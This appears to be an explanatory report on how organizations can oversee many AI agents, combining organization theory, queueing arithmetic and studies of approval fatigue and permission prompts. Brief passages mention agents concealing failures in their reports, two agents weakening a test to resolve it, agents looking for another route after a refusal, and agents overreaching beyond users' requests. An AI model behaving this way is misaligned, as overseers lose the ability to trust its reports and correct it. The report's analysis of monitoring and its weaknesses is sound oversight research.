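# Human oversight of many AI agents: reducing the load or expanding the capacity

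## Oversight load and the four ways organizations deal with overload

Human oversight of AI agents means noticing, judging and correcting what the agents do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a large language model, wrapped in software, that plans a step, acts through tools such as a code editor or a database, observes the outcome and repeats. Agents that can affect what other agents do or know form a multi-agent system, and a multi-agent deployment is such a system put to work by an organization. Overseers are the people responsible for what a group of these agents does.

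Agents are multiplying faster than overseers. The clearest figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Agents had first overtaken people only in March, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Even non-technical employees would need about half the working week to read everything their agents produce. Agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

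Anthropic is an extreme case. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, marketplaces, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that, outside coding, few organizations deliberately connect their agents to one another. But the supply of agents is unlikely to limit organizations for long. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models.

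Idle agents are not in themselves a safety problem, because an agent waiting for approval does no damage. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The risk arises when a company tries to reduce idle time by letting agents proceed without an answer, or when a hurried overseer answers requests without reviewing them.

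### What makes up the load

An exception is a case that an agent's rules and targets do not settle. A coding agent that finds two contradictory requirements has an exception; one that finds a misspelled variable can simply fix it. Escalation is the act of referring an exception to an overseer. The oversight load of a group of agents is the human attention it demands per hour:

oversight load = (exceptions per hour × minutes per exception) + minutes of routine checking per hour

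Suppose a single overseer handles ten exceptions an hour at four minutes each and spends another ten minutes on routine checking. The overseer is then busy for 50 minutes of every hour, a utilization of 83 percent. Queueing theory predicts long waits well before utilization reaches 100 percent.

The oversight load includes routine checking because agents do not always escalate when they should. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points to agents whose reports conceal failures. It also explains why each exception takes so long to review. To judge one decision, an overseer may have to follow the agent's written reasoning, tool choices, changes of plan and exchanges with other components, all of which arrive faster than anyone can read them.

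Oversight capacity is the attention that overseers can supply per hour to meet this load while still catching errors at an acceptable rate. An overseer who clears a queue by approving everything unread adds no capacity. Counting agents is also a poor way to measure capacity, because ten agents that rarely raise an exception can demand less attention than one that raises them all day. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, puts the number that people can follow at "perhaps fewer than ten", but he offers no data.

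The running example is a software company with 60 agents in three groups of 20, each with one overseer. Coding agents write changes to the product, testing agents write and run the tests, and deployment agents release the changes to customers and watch the live service. The company plans to grow to 120 agents and has not yet decided what to do about its three overseers. Specialist groups like these exist in practice. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) contains notes on a talk by Clement Pang, who develops software for running many agents. Pang recommended organizing agents like a company with specialists and treating the work as a graph in which some tasks block others.

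### Attention as the scarce resource

The idea that organizations run short of attention rather than information goes back to Herbert Simon, who wrote in a 1971 essay that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015) reprints his opening example, in which his neighbors bought their daughter a pair of rabbits, the rabbits bred, and a world rich in rabbits became a world poor in lettuce. Agents' output consumes the attention of the people who must read it, so whether there is too much output depends on how much attention they have.

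Simon drew a design rule from this that a new unit or computer system saves the rest of the organization attention only if it absorbs more information than it gives out. *Information and Attention*, an essay on his talk, sums up the rule as listening and thinking more and talking less. Suppose the software company installs a supervisor agent, which assigns, checks or stops the work of other agents. The agent meets Simon's rule if it reads 300 messages and passes on 20 lines. If it attaches a comment to each of the 300 messages, the overseers are worse off than before.

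Agents also have limits. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) compares the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, with the bounded rationality that Simon and James March ascribed to human decision makers. So adding a supervisor agent moves the bottleneck and may widen it, but does not remove it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) therefore treats overseeing a fleet as a problem of allocating attention, in which the central design decision is when an agent should stop and ask.

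### How exceptions overload a hierarchy

In *Organization Design* (1974), the American organization theorist Jay Galbraith worked out how limited attention affects the structure of a whole organization. He wanted to explain why organizations with uncertain tasks take different forms from those with predictable ones, and he named Simon's theory of cognitive limits as his guiding influence.

His argument begins with a task too large for one person, which the organization divides among specialized groups whose work must fit together at the end. If everyone knew in advance what the task required, they could plan it once and carry out the plan. Usually they do not know, so they have to get the missing information while they work. Task uncertainty is the gap between the information a task needs and the information available before it starts. The greater the uncertainty, the more information decision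 makers must process during the work to reach a given level of performance.

Organizations first handle this in ways that take little effort. They write rules for the situations they can foresee, so that groups can act consistently without talking. For situations that no rule covers, they use the hierarchy: a worker refers the exception to a manager who oversees all the groups it affects. As exceptions grow more frequent, managers stop deciding methods and set targets instead. A group with a completion date and a budget can choose its own methods and needs help only when it is going to miss either target.

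In the software company, a rule might be that no change is released with a failing test. If a coding agent thinks the test itself is wrong, that is an exception that concerns the overseers of both coding and testing. A target might be to keep the rate of failed customer requests under a set limit in each release, with the agents free to tune the software as they like within that limit.

Each of these devices works only while there are few enough exceptions for the hierarchy to answer. New products, tighter deadlines or unfamiliar customers raise uncertainty, which creates more exceptions than the managers at the top can keep up with. Answers come late, and work stops or goes ahead on guesses. Galbraith argued that an overloaded organization can either reduce the amount of information it has to process or increase its capacity to process it, and he described two strategies for each.

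### The four strategies and what they cost

Adding slack resources is the simplest way to reduce the need for information processing. Managers extend completion dates, loosen budgets or keep stocks of parts between stages. A loose schedule can absorb a two-day delay that would have disrupted a tight one, so nobody has to refer the delay upward. Galbraith warned that, in return, customers wait longer, budgets grow, inventory ties up capital, and designers settle for a product that performs less well than it could.

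Self-contained tasks reduce the need by redrawing the groups. The organization forms one group per product or type of customer, rather than one department per skill, and gives each group the full set of skills and equipment it needs. Three client groups that used to compete for the same specialists no longer do, so a manager doesn't have to rank their claims. The organization loses specialization, however. A small group cannot keep an expert in every narrow field busy, so it uses generalists or pays for duplicates.

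Vertical information systems raise capacity by gathering information where it arises and carrying it to decision makers in usable form, often enough for them to revise the plan before it goes badly wrong. Galbraith included both machines and people in this strategy, such as a computer that summarizes reports or an assistant who helps a manager digest them. The organization has to spend resources on transmitting and processing the data.

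Lateral relations raise capacity by letting groups settle shared problems at the level where the information already is. They range from a telephone call between two managers, through liaison roles and task forces, to matrix structures in which one person reports to two bosses. They take up managers' time, because joint decisions require discussion, and the organization must pay the salaries of any full-time coordinators.

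Galbraith proposed that these four strategies are exhaustive. An organization can combine them, and he expected it to pick the cheapest for its circumstances, but it must use at least one. He reasoned that the information a task requires and the capacity to process it always come into balance, and that if managers do not balance them deliberately, the balance will come through late deliveries and overspent budgets. He counted this as choosing slack, because "not to decide is to decide." This was a hypothesis, and the empirical tests came later.

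The four categories cover every response partly because they are so broad. If the software company hired a fourth overseer, that would do much the same as the assistants whom Galbraith counted under vertical systems. If it cancelled half of its planned growth, it would be lowering its performance target, which is a form of slack. The claim about defaults still applies to agents. If the company doubles its agents and changes nothing else, either agents will wait for answers and releases will slip, or overseers will approve work they have not read and errors will reach customers. Choosing slack deliberately at least lets the company decide which kind of performance to give up.

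In a 1977 book, Galbraith added a fifth option: an organization can act on its environment so that less uncertainty reaches it. James Thompson had already described such moves in *Organizations in Action* (1967). *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists them, including smoothing the flow of inputs and outputs and, as a last resort, rationing. The software company could accept customers' requests in weekly batches, or get a supplier to promise a month's notice before changing an interface. In *Reducing Uncertainty* (1999), Kamps and Pólos rebuilt part of Thompson's theory in formal logic and checked the derivations with a theorem-proving program. They found an implication that earlier readers had missed, that organizations will try to reduce the constraints in their environment. This follows from Thompson's premises, but the derivation does not show that firms actually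 do it.

### Three kinds of interdependence

Interdependence, the degree to which one unit's work depends on what another does, makes exceptions harder to judge. If sixty agents had uncertain but unrelated tasks, an overseer could judge their exceptions one at a time, so uncertainty alone does not cause overload. Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence, and *Interdependence* (Victor and Blackburn, 1987) defines them by the flow of work.

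Under pooled interdependence, each unit makes its own contribution to the whole and no work passes between units. Examples are two coding agents that fix unrelated bugs, and the simulated firefighters in *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026), where a manager sends each one to cut different trees. Under sequential interdependence, one unit's output is another's input. For example, a deployment agent can release a change only after a testing agent has passed it. Under reciprocal interdependence, the work goes back and forth. A testing agent returns a failing change, the coding agent rewrites it, and the rewrite alters what the testing agent must test.

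*When Coordination Is Avoidable* (2026) turns these kinds into a test that an engineer can run on a diagram of the dependencies between agents. In pooled work, no arrows connect the agents. In sequential work, arrows connect them but never form a loop. Work is reciprocal only if there is a loop and at least one line of feedback can change which outcomes remain open to another agent. If a testing agent only returns a receipt, the diagram has a loop, but that loop does not make the work reciprocal.

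Thompson matched each kind to a means of coordination. Pooled work needs only standard rules, sequential work needs a plan or schedule, and reciprocal work needs mutual adjustment, in which the parties keep responding to each other. The demand for attention rises in that order. Reid and colleagues warn, however, that copies of one agent share its flaws, which produces correlated failures unlike any in a workforce of independently minded employees. Twenty coding agents with the same model and instructions may look like a pool of independent workers and still all make the same mistake at the same time.

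The scale has a known weakness, in that it ranks the kinds without measuring them. Victor and Blackburn repeat a question from earlier critics: are three pooled interdependencies more or less than one reciprocal one? They propose an index instead:

dependence of a unit = (F² + B²) / (R² + F² + B²)

R stands for the outcomes a unit controls by its own actions, F for those another unit controls outright, and B for those that depend on how well the two units' actions match. The index runs from 0 for a fully independent unit to 1 for a fully dependent one. In their example, a sales manager whose reward depends entirely on whether a credit manager approves the orders scores 1. The inputs are a manager's own estimates, so the index is only as accurate as they are.

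The classic theory assumes that managers understand a task well enough to map its dependencies before work begins. *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design* (Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati, 2020) argues that this is now often untrue for human workers, who define part of their own work as they go. The assumption is hardly more accurate for AI agents, which plan their next steps as they run. For example, a coding agent halfway through a bug fix may rewrite a module that six other agents rely on. Organizations therefore need to redraw the dependency map for agents regularly, using records of what the agents actually did.

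Thompson held that organizations seeking to limit the effort spent on coordination first group reciprocally interdependent positions, then sequentially interdependent ones, and group similar positions only where neither kind of link exists. The software company instead grouped its agents by similarity, so the back-and-forth between coding and testing crosses a boundary between two overseers every time, and the handover to deployment crosses another. Growth will make this worse, because doubling the agents from 60 to 120 roughly quadruples the number of pairs whose links might need attention, from 1,770 to 7,140. Most pairs will never interact, but how many do depends largely on how the company arranges the work.

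Decoupling means limiting the links between units so that a change or fault in one does not require action in another. Two of Galbraith's four strategies, slack and self-containment, achieve this, so decoupling is not a fifth. Slack loosens a link. For example, deployment agents with a day's stock of tested changes can carry on when testing stops. Self-containment moves a link inside a group, so that no one outside has to deal with it. Simon called the result a nearly decomposable system, which Waites describes as one whose parts interact far more internally than with one another, so that for short periods each part can run almost as if the others were not there. An overseer of such a part can judge most exceptions without knowing what the other parts are doing.

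### From strategies to oversight measures

*Harder Than the Task* (2026), a paper on what makes work difficult for AI agents, applies this body of theory to them. It presents the coordination mechanisms as alternatives that can sometimes complement one another. The software company's overseers could introduce a version of each of Galbraith's strategies within weeks.

| Strategy | Effect | Measure in the software company | What the company pays |
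|---|---|---|---|
| Slack resources | Fewer exceptions | Deployment agents may run a day late, or a fifth over their computing budget, before they escalate | Slower releases and higher computing bills |
| Self-contained tasks | Fewer exceptions that involve several overseers | Three product groups replace the three functional ones, each with its own coding, testing and deployment agents and the authority to release | Less specialized agents, and three sets of tools and access rights to maintain |
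| Vertical information systems | Less attention per exception | A monitoring tool merges duplicate alerts, ranks the rest by risk and attaches the relevant evidence | The cost of building and running the tool, and the errors it ranks too low |
| Lateral relations | More exceptions settled without an overseer | A testing agent sends a failing change straight back to the coding agent, and they escalate only after three failed attempts | Computing time for the exchanges, and agreements between agents that no person has seen |

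The last two rows have drawbacks that Galbraith had little reason to consider. A manager in his factories who settled a problem with a colleague over the telephone was responsible for the decision and could explain it afterwards. Two agents that resolve a failing test between themselves may do so by weakening the test. The measures also affect one another. Once the company regroups by product, the coding agent and the testing agent answer to the same overseer, who can spot a weakened test more easily than two overseers who each see half of the exchange.

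## Measuring how much oversight a group of agents needs

To choose among these measures, the software company needs to know how much human attention its 60 agents take up and how long they wait for it. It can make a first estimate from five records.

| Record | How to count it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions per agent per hour | Divide by the hours the agent was running, not by hours on the clock | Agents stuck in a queue raise no new exceptions, so an overloaded system looks calm |
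| Minutes per exception, and their spread | Time every case from the moment the overseer turns to it, and keep the individual times as well as the average | A few very long cases disappear into a reassuring average |
| Rework | Add the minutes of every later correction to the case in which the error got through | Hasty approvals look efficient |
| Queue age | Note the age of the oldest unanswered exception every few minutes | The average wait of answered cases leaves out the ones still waiting |
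| Undo window | For each type of action, estimate how long someone can still reverse it at little cost | Nobody can tell whether an answer came in time |

Minutes per exception are easy to undercount. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Petridis, 2026) studied 12 people who use agents every day. When they switched to other work while an agent ran, their attention fragmented and they lost the context they needed to resume the task. The count should include the time an overseer spends recovering that context before judging the exception.

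Counting finished pieces of work also helps. Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, simulated mixed teams of developers and agents and separated the time people spend on monitoring from the time they spend on escalations. Each supervised agent requires a certain number of monitoring hours, each finished piece of work has some probability of leading to an escalation, and each escalation takes some hours to resolve. Suppose the software company switches to a model that finishes twice as many changes per hour and fails equally often per change. With the same number of agents, monitoring hours stay the same but escalations double.

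### How long an exception waits

Suppose the logs show that each agent raises 0.5 exceptions per hour and each exception takes five minutes to handle. Sixty agents then raise 30 exceptions per hour, which need 150 minutes of attention. Three overseers have 180 minutes per hour between them, so their utilization is 83 percent. The remaining 30 minutes have to cover all routine checking.

If exceptions arrived at even intervals and each took exactly five minutes, nobody would ever wait. In practice several arrive at once, and the time that overseers spent idle a quarter of an hour earlier is of no use to them now. Queueing theory estimates the resulting delay. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposal for building an organization's rules into the software that runs its agents, applies a standard model called the M/M/c queue to escalations. Here c is the number of overseers, and the two Ms stand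 for assumptions about randomness. In this model:

mean wait = P / (cμ − λ)

P is the probability that a new exception finds every overseer busy. The number of exceptions one overseer can finish per hour is μ, and λ is the number that arrive per hour, so the bottom line is the overseers' spare capacity. The Erlang C formula, which telephone engineers use to staff switchboards, supplies P. For three overseers it is:

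P = B / (1 + a + a²/2 + B), where a = λ/μ and B = a³ / (6 × (1 − a/3))

In the example, λ is 30 and μ is 12, so a is 2.5 and P is 0.70. Spare capacity is 36 − 30 = 6 exceptions an hour. Dividing 0.70 by 6 gives a mean wait of 0.117 hours, or about 7 minutes.

If the company adds six agents, a tenth more, λ rises to 33. P rises only to 0.85, but spare capacity halves to 3 exceptions an hour, and the mean wait rises from 7 minutes to about 17. At 72 agents, the overseers have no spare capacity. At the planned 120 agents, 60 exceptions arrive each hour and the overseers can finish at most 36, so the queue grows by 24 an hour. After an eight-hour day, 192 exceptions are unanswered, which is more than five hours' work for all three overseers.

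Near the limit, small measurement errors matter a great deal. If the company forgot to count the one minute it takes to recover context for each exception, the true handling time is six minutes, and the three overseers are at 100 percent of capacity with the current 60 agents.

The calculation assumes that the overseers are interchangeable and take exceptions from a single queue, first come, first served. At the company, each overseer looks after one group of 20 agents, so there are three separate queues, and an exception about testing can wait while the deployment overseer is idle. The same arithmetic then gives a mean wait of 25 minutes instead of 7, or 55 minutes with 22 agents per group.

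The model also assumes that exceptions arrive independently, at a steady average rate. But copies of one agent can fail together, as Reid and colleagues warned, so twenty exceptions might arrive in the same minute. The rate may also depend on the length of the queue. In Herbold's simulation, a backlog of unanswered escalations slows the agents' work, adds bugs and makes further escalations more likely. Herbold assumed this feedback, but it is plausible and would make an overloaded team deteriorate faster than the M/M/c model predicts.

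The queue grows without limit only if agents start other work while they wait. If every agent stops until it has an answer, the stopped agents raise no new exceptions, so the queue eventually stops growing. At 120 agents, the system would settle with about 72 agents running and 48 stopped, each for about 80 minutes per exception. The logs would then show 36 exceptions an hour, or 0.3 per agent. A manager who divided by clock hours, which include the time agents spend stopped, would wrongly conclude that the agents had become more independent since the expansion.

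### Why the average review time misleads

The M/M/c model assumes a particular spread of handling times, with many short cases and fewer long ones. Reviewing agents' work can produce a much wider spread. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, analyzed what this does to a team that reviews AI drafts. They used the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which covers a single reviewer and any distribution of handling times, as long as arrivals are still random and independent:

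mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v²)/2 × mean handling time

Here ρ is utilization, and v is the coefficient of variation of the handling times (their standard deviation divided by their mean). The first factor measures congestion and the second measures variability. Two reviewers with the same workload and average speed can therefore have very different queues if one's handling times vary more.

Suppose a reviewer receives six tasks an hour. If she does the work by hand, each task takes 8 minutes on average, with a coefficient of variation of 0.5. Her utilization is 80 percent and the mean wait is 4 × 0.625 × 8 = 20 minutes. If an agent does the work instead, she reviews each task in 2 minutes, but in 5 percent of cases she misses an error that later takes her 100 minutes to fix. Her average time per task falls to 7 minutes and her utilization to 70 percent, so by the usual measures she has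 become more productive. But the coefficient of variation rises to about 3.1, and the mean wait rises to 2.33 × 5.35 × 7 = 87 minutes.

The rare errors are harmful because all other work waits while the overseer repairs them, and about ten new tasks arrive during a single repair. Bartolucci and Vivo call this divergence the variance wedge. They point out that outsourcing or delegating to junior staff can have the same effect, so it is not specific to AI.

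Slower reviewing can therefore shorten the queue. If the reviewer in the example took 4 minutes instead of 2, and this cut escaped errors from 5 percent to 2 percent, the mean wait would fall from 87 minutes to 29. The company can find out whether the extra minutes catch that many errors only if it has linked rework to the original reviews.

Long cases are also hard to measure because they are rare. Someone who timed 20 of these reviews would have a 36 percent chance of seeing no rework, and would then record a steady 2 minutes per task and a utilization of 20 percent. Bartolucci and Vivo consider the spread of handling times the hardest quantity to estimate for this reason, and they recommend following tasks long after handoff. They also warn that rework done outside the measured team makes the AI route look like less work than it is. In the software company, for example, a coding overseer's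 hasty approval may cause an incident that the deployment overseer has to resolve.

Waits grow even longer when work arrives in bursts. For this case, Bartolucci and Vivo use John Kingman's approximation, which replaces the 1 in the variability factor with the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals. If the coefficient of variation is 2 instead of 1, the reviewer's wait for manual work rises from 20 minutes to about 68, with no change in her workload. The approximation is meant for heavily loaded queues, so it is least reliable for overseers with plenty of spare time.

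### When reviewers check less, and when AI relieves them

So far the reviewer has spent the same time on every task. Bartolucci and Vivo next let her choose. She glances at a draft, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and checks it properly only if that probability is above a threshold:

threshold = cost of reviewer time / (effectiveness of review × cost of an escaped error)

Each minute the reviewer spends checking a draft delays everything else in the queue, and the total delay grows with congestion. As it grows, she raises the threshold of error risk below which she lets drafts through unread, and she spends less time on those she does check. In one calculation, the arrival rate stays fixed while risky drafts become more common. The threshold rises from 11 percent to 33 percent, so drafts with nearly a one-in-three chance of error pass unchecked. Utilization rises only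 from 50 to 62 percent, which few managers would regard as overload.

Bartolucci and Vivo derived this behavior from a model and did not observe it in a workplace. The result is uncomfortable because the reviewer is minimizing the combined harm from errors and delay, not acting out of fatigue or carelessness. Any fall in the accuracy of the checks she does carry out would add to the problem. The software company could look for the effect by recording the queue length at each approval. If approvals without inspection cluster in the busy hours, its overseers are raising their thresholds.

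Attackers can also exploit a fixed threshold. Bartolucci and Vivo note that those who learn which cases receive little scrutiny can aim just below it, and they suggest making some inspections random. Random checks are also the only ones that give an unbiased estimate of how many errors get through in drafts that nobody would otherwise have opened.

Their other result concerns teams that already have more work than they can do by hand. Handing tasks to AI relieves such a team only if review plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the task manually, however fast the AI writes its draft. Enough of the tasks must also go through AI:

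minimum share = (manual workload − capacity) / (manual workload − workload with every task handled by AI)

Suppose the reviewer from the example receives eight tasks an hour. Doing them all by hand would take 64 minutes, four more than she has. If AI handled them all, review and rework would take 56 minutes. The minimum share is 4/8, so more than half the tasks must go through AI to keep the queue from growing. At nine tasks an hour, no share is large enough, because review and rework would take 63 minutes even if AI handled every task.

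A queue that has stopped growing may still be far too long. With all eight tasks handled by AI, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives a mean wait of 524 minutes, or almost nine hours. In this example, AI shortens waits only above about 7.3 tasks an hour, when the wait is already close to four hours with or without it. In Bartolucci and Vivo's own, less extreme example, manual tasks take an hour, AI-assisted tasks take 51 minutes but vary more, and AI begins to shorten waits once manual utilization passes 76 percent. A company has to measure its own rework to know which case it resembles.

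### Answers that come too late

Whether a seven-minute wait is acceptable depends on the action. An engineer can reverse a change to a test file next week, but nobody can undo an email to every customer once it has gone out. Besanson calls the time within which someone can undo an action without growing losses its reversibility window, and concludes that escalation does not work as oversight for that action if the expected wait for an overseer is longer than the window. The organization then has to add overseers, escalate earlier, block the action outright, or refuse it whenever nobody answers in time.

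SARC requires software to deny an escalated action by default if nobody rules on it in time. In Besanson's worked example, an agent that wants to place a purchase order of €50,000 or more must stop and ask a manager, and the software denies the order if no ruling arrives within 600 seconds. Approving orders on a timeout would let them through unreviewed when the overseers are busiest. Besanson adds that a company must decide how many people will answer escalations when it decides which actions to escalate, because each new trigger lengthens the queue for all the others.

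Besanson's rule compares the window with the average wait, which is too lenient. In the M/M/c model, the share of exceptions that wait longer than a time t is P × e^(−(cμ − λ)t). With 60 agents and a single queue, the mean wait is 7 minutes, which is within a ten-minute window, yet 26 percent of exceptions wait longer than ten minutes before anyone looks at them. When the overseer's decision time is included, 46 percent have no answer after ten minutes, and with 66 agents the share is 67 percent. The true shares would be somewhat lower, because expired requests no longer take up anyone's time. Even so, the company should compare the window with the slowest answers it is willing to tolerate, counting both the wait and the decision time.

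Automatically denying a request that no one has answered is not always safe either. If a deployment agent asks permission to withdraw a faulty release and the software denies the request after ten minutes, customers are left with the faulty release. Each type of action needs its own default response as well as its own time limit.

An overseer who knew each request's window could also answer the most urgent requests first, which the first-come, first-served model doesn't account for. Agents currently give little help in judging urgency. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compared them to children, who treat an unopened juice box as just as much of an emergency as a bleeding finger.

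### What idle agents do and do not show

In Anthropic's study of its own workforce, Wilmers and colleagues found six agent hours for every employee hour. That ratio depends on definitions that 박정환 sets out in a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). The study counted only interactive sessions that an employee had started, and added together the hours of all the subagents that an agent launched. It excluded waits of more than 30 minutes and calculated human hours as headcount times 40. Anthropic released no raw data, so nobody outside can recalculate the ratio under other definitions.

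These choices can make the ratio overstate or understate the oversight load. Ten subagents that work for an hour add ten agent hours, but if they report to one agent, their overseer may receive a single question. The ratio also leaves out fully autonomous agents, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, even though somebody still has to spend time on those agents' errors when they are discovered. The published figures don't include exceptions or handling times, so nobody can calculate an oversight load from them.

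Estimated reading time comes closer to measuring attention. Wilmers and colleagues converted the agents' output into words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports that a week's output would take a person in marketing and communications 12 hours to read, and one in legal, policy and trust 26 hours. The figure is 43 hours in finance and accounting, which is more than a working week, and 424 hours in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a full week. These figures are an upper limit on routine checking, because nobody has to read everything an agent writes. Even so, an engineer who set aside ten hours a week for reading would see only about 2 percent of the output.

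People at Anthropic have responded by putting more effort into managing agents. The share of interactive sessions devoted to this "meta-work" rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026, and Hochstein gives 29 percent for the infrastructure group, the highest of any group. The overall figure comes from an automatic classifier run on 2,000 one-line summaries of chats, which counted planning and reviewing for other agents, building dashboards and writing standing instructions as meta-work. Some of this work is oversight, and some is meant to reduce the oversight needed later. Because the share is of sessions rather than hours, it can't be used to measure utilization.

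Agents in the study spent about 80 percent of session time waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the study's conclusion that human attention has become "the bottleneck for agent output". This is a fair conclusion about output, since faster agents would have produced little more.

The figure is much less informative about oversight, because an agent can wait for a person even when there is no queue. Suppose somebody runs one agent, which works for 2 minutes and then waits 8 minutes while she reads and thinks about the result. The agent is idle 80 percent of the time, although no other request is waiting and she is reviewing with care. In the running example, agents that stop for every exception are idle for about a tenth of the time at 60 agents and 40 percent at 120, and most of that increase is delay in a queue. The same percentage can come from thorough review, from a backlog or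 from people sitting in meetings.

Agents can also be idle without waiting for people. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed an overnight run in which agents built 11 features of a phone app in 14.6 hours. Another agent, acting as manager, approved the plans, yet the model was working only 26 percent of the time. The rest of the time went to things like test runs, builds, checks in a phone simulator and pauses between turns. After some changes to the setup, the next run produced twice as many features.

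The software company should therefore record when an agent makes each request, when an overseer opens it, and when the overseer answers. The time before the request is opened is the wait in the queue, which more capacity or fewer exceptions would shorten. The time from opening to answer is the review itself. If total idle time falls because reviews have shrunk from five minutes to twenty seconds, the company should find out what its overseers have stopped reading.

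## How human review fails when approvals pile up

In the queueing formulas, an exception is finished once an overseer answers it, whether or not she has read it. With 120 agents, the software company's three overseers cannot keep up if they spend five minutes on each exception. If they spend one minute instead and share a single queue, they are busy only a third of the time and exceptions wait less than three seconds on average. A manager who watched only the queue would conclude that the expansion had gone well, even if the overseers were answering exceptions without reading them.

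People who face a stream of approval requests tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Overload then leads to careless approvals rather than delays. Approval prompts encourage this because the agent waits until someone answers, and approving is the quickest way to get it moving again. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permission requests, participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or time pressure rather than growing trust in the agent.

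Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. The reports cover only cases that ended in damage, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to it.

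### Anthropic's trial of permission prompts

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), Anthropic's article about its coding agent, reports a direct test of human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though no dangerous command ever ran.

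Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. An automated check, in which a second model judges each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 commands that the check allowed, so adding human review to the check would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

Testers also got worse during a session. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This decline is what we would expect from approval fatigue, but it explains only a small part of the failure. If testers had kept up their early refusal rate, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, so shorter sessions and more breaks would not have fixed this kind of review.

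The trial's design limits what it can show about real work. The testers were not working on their own projects, and paid participants may mainly want to finish the session. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, which dangerous commands in real work often are not. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The trial also counted only dangerous commands, so it does not measure how often people or the check raised false alarms.

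Anthropic sells the product and used the result to justify making the automated check the default. Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that the check still lets 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. If human review catches one danger in seven, that advice is odd unless such a review is very different from answering a permission prompt.

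*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance for consequences such as spending money or deleting something. Yan's figures imply that the first group stopped about 60 percent of the overreaches, the automated reviewer 54 percent, and the group with rules 40 percent. The groups were small, so the gap between the first two could easily be due to chance.

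People may have done so much better here because the run was short, the prompts described each action in plain words, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused, compared with one prompt per session in Anthropic's trial. Yan's third group also shows that fewer prompts do not guarantee closer reading. Its members mostly chose the rule "ask me", which cut their prompts from 18 to about 11. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreaches that still went through.

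### Single actions and whole plans

Anthropic found that in ordinary use of Claude Code, people reject 3 percent of requests for a single permission but 39 percent of plans for a whole task. The same population of users therefore rejects whole plans thirteen times as often as single permissions.

A plan is easier to disagree with than a command because it states what the agent is trying to do, it arrives before any work is lost, and the person who set the task knows what she wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents tend to look for another route after a refusal, so refusing a single command may achieve little if the reviewer objected to the purpose of the action rather than to the particular permission.

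The contrast between the two rates is good evidence that people engage with plans, but neither rate measures how well they detect danger. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and plans probably deserve rejection more often than routine commands do. To test whether people also catch more errors when reviewing plans, researchers would need to put the same fault into a plan and a permission prompt and compare how often people notice it.

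*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developers, also suggests that what is being reviewed matters more than the reviewer's character. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than others. The 203 respondents described their own habits and were not a representative sample, so the percentages are rough.

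Some agent systems already ask people to approve larger units of work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a research design called ACE that replaces step-by-step approval prompts with one decision about an abstract plan. Devin, a commercial coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and then of the finished code change. The second checkpoint is necessary because agents revise their plans as they work, but it can still miss actions that leave no trace in the code, such as reading a password file.

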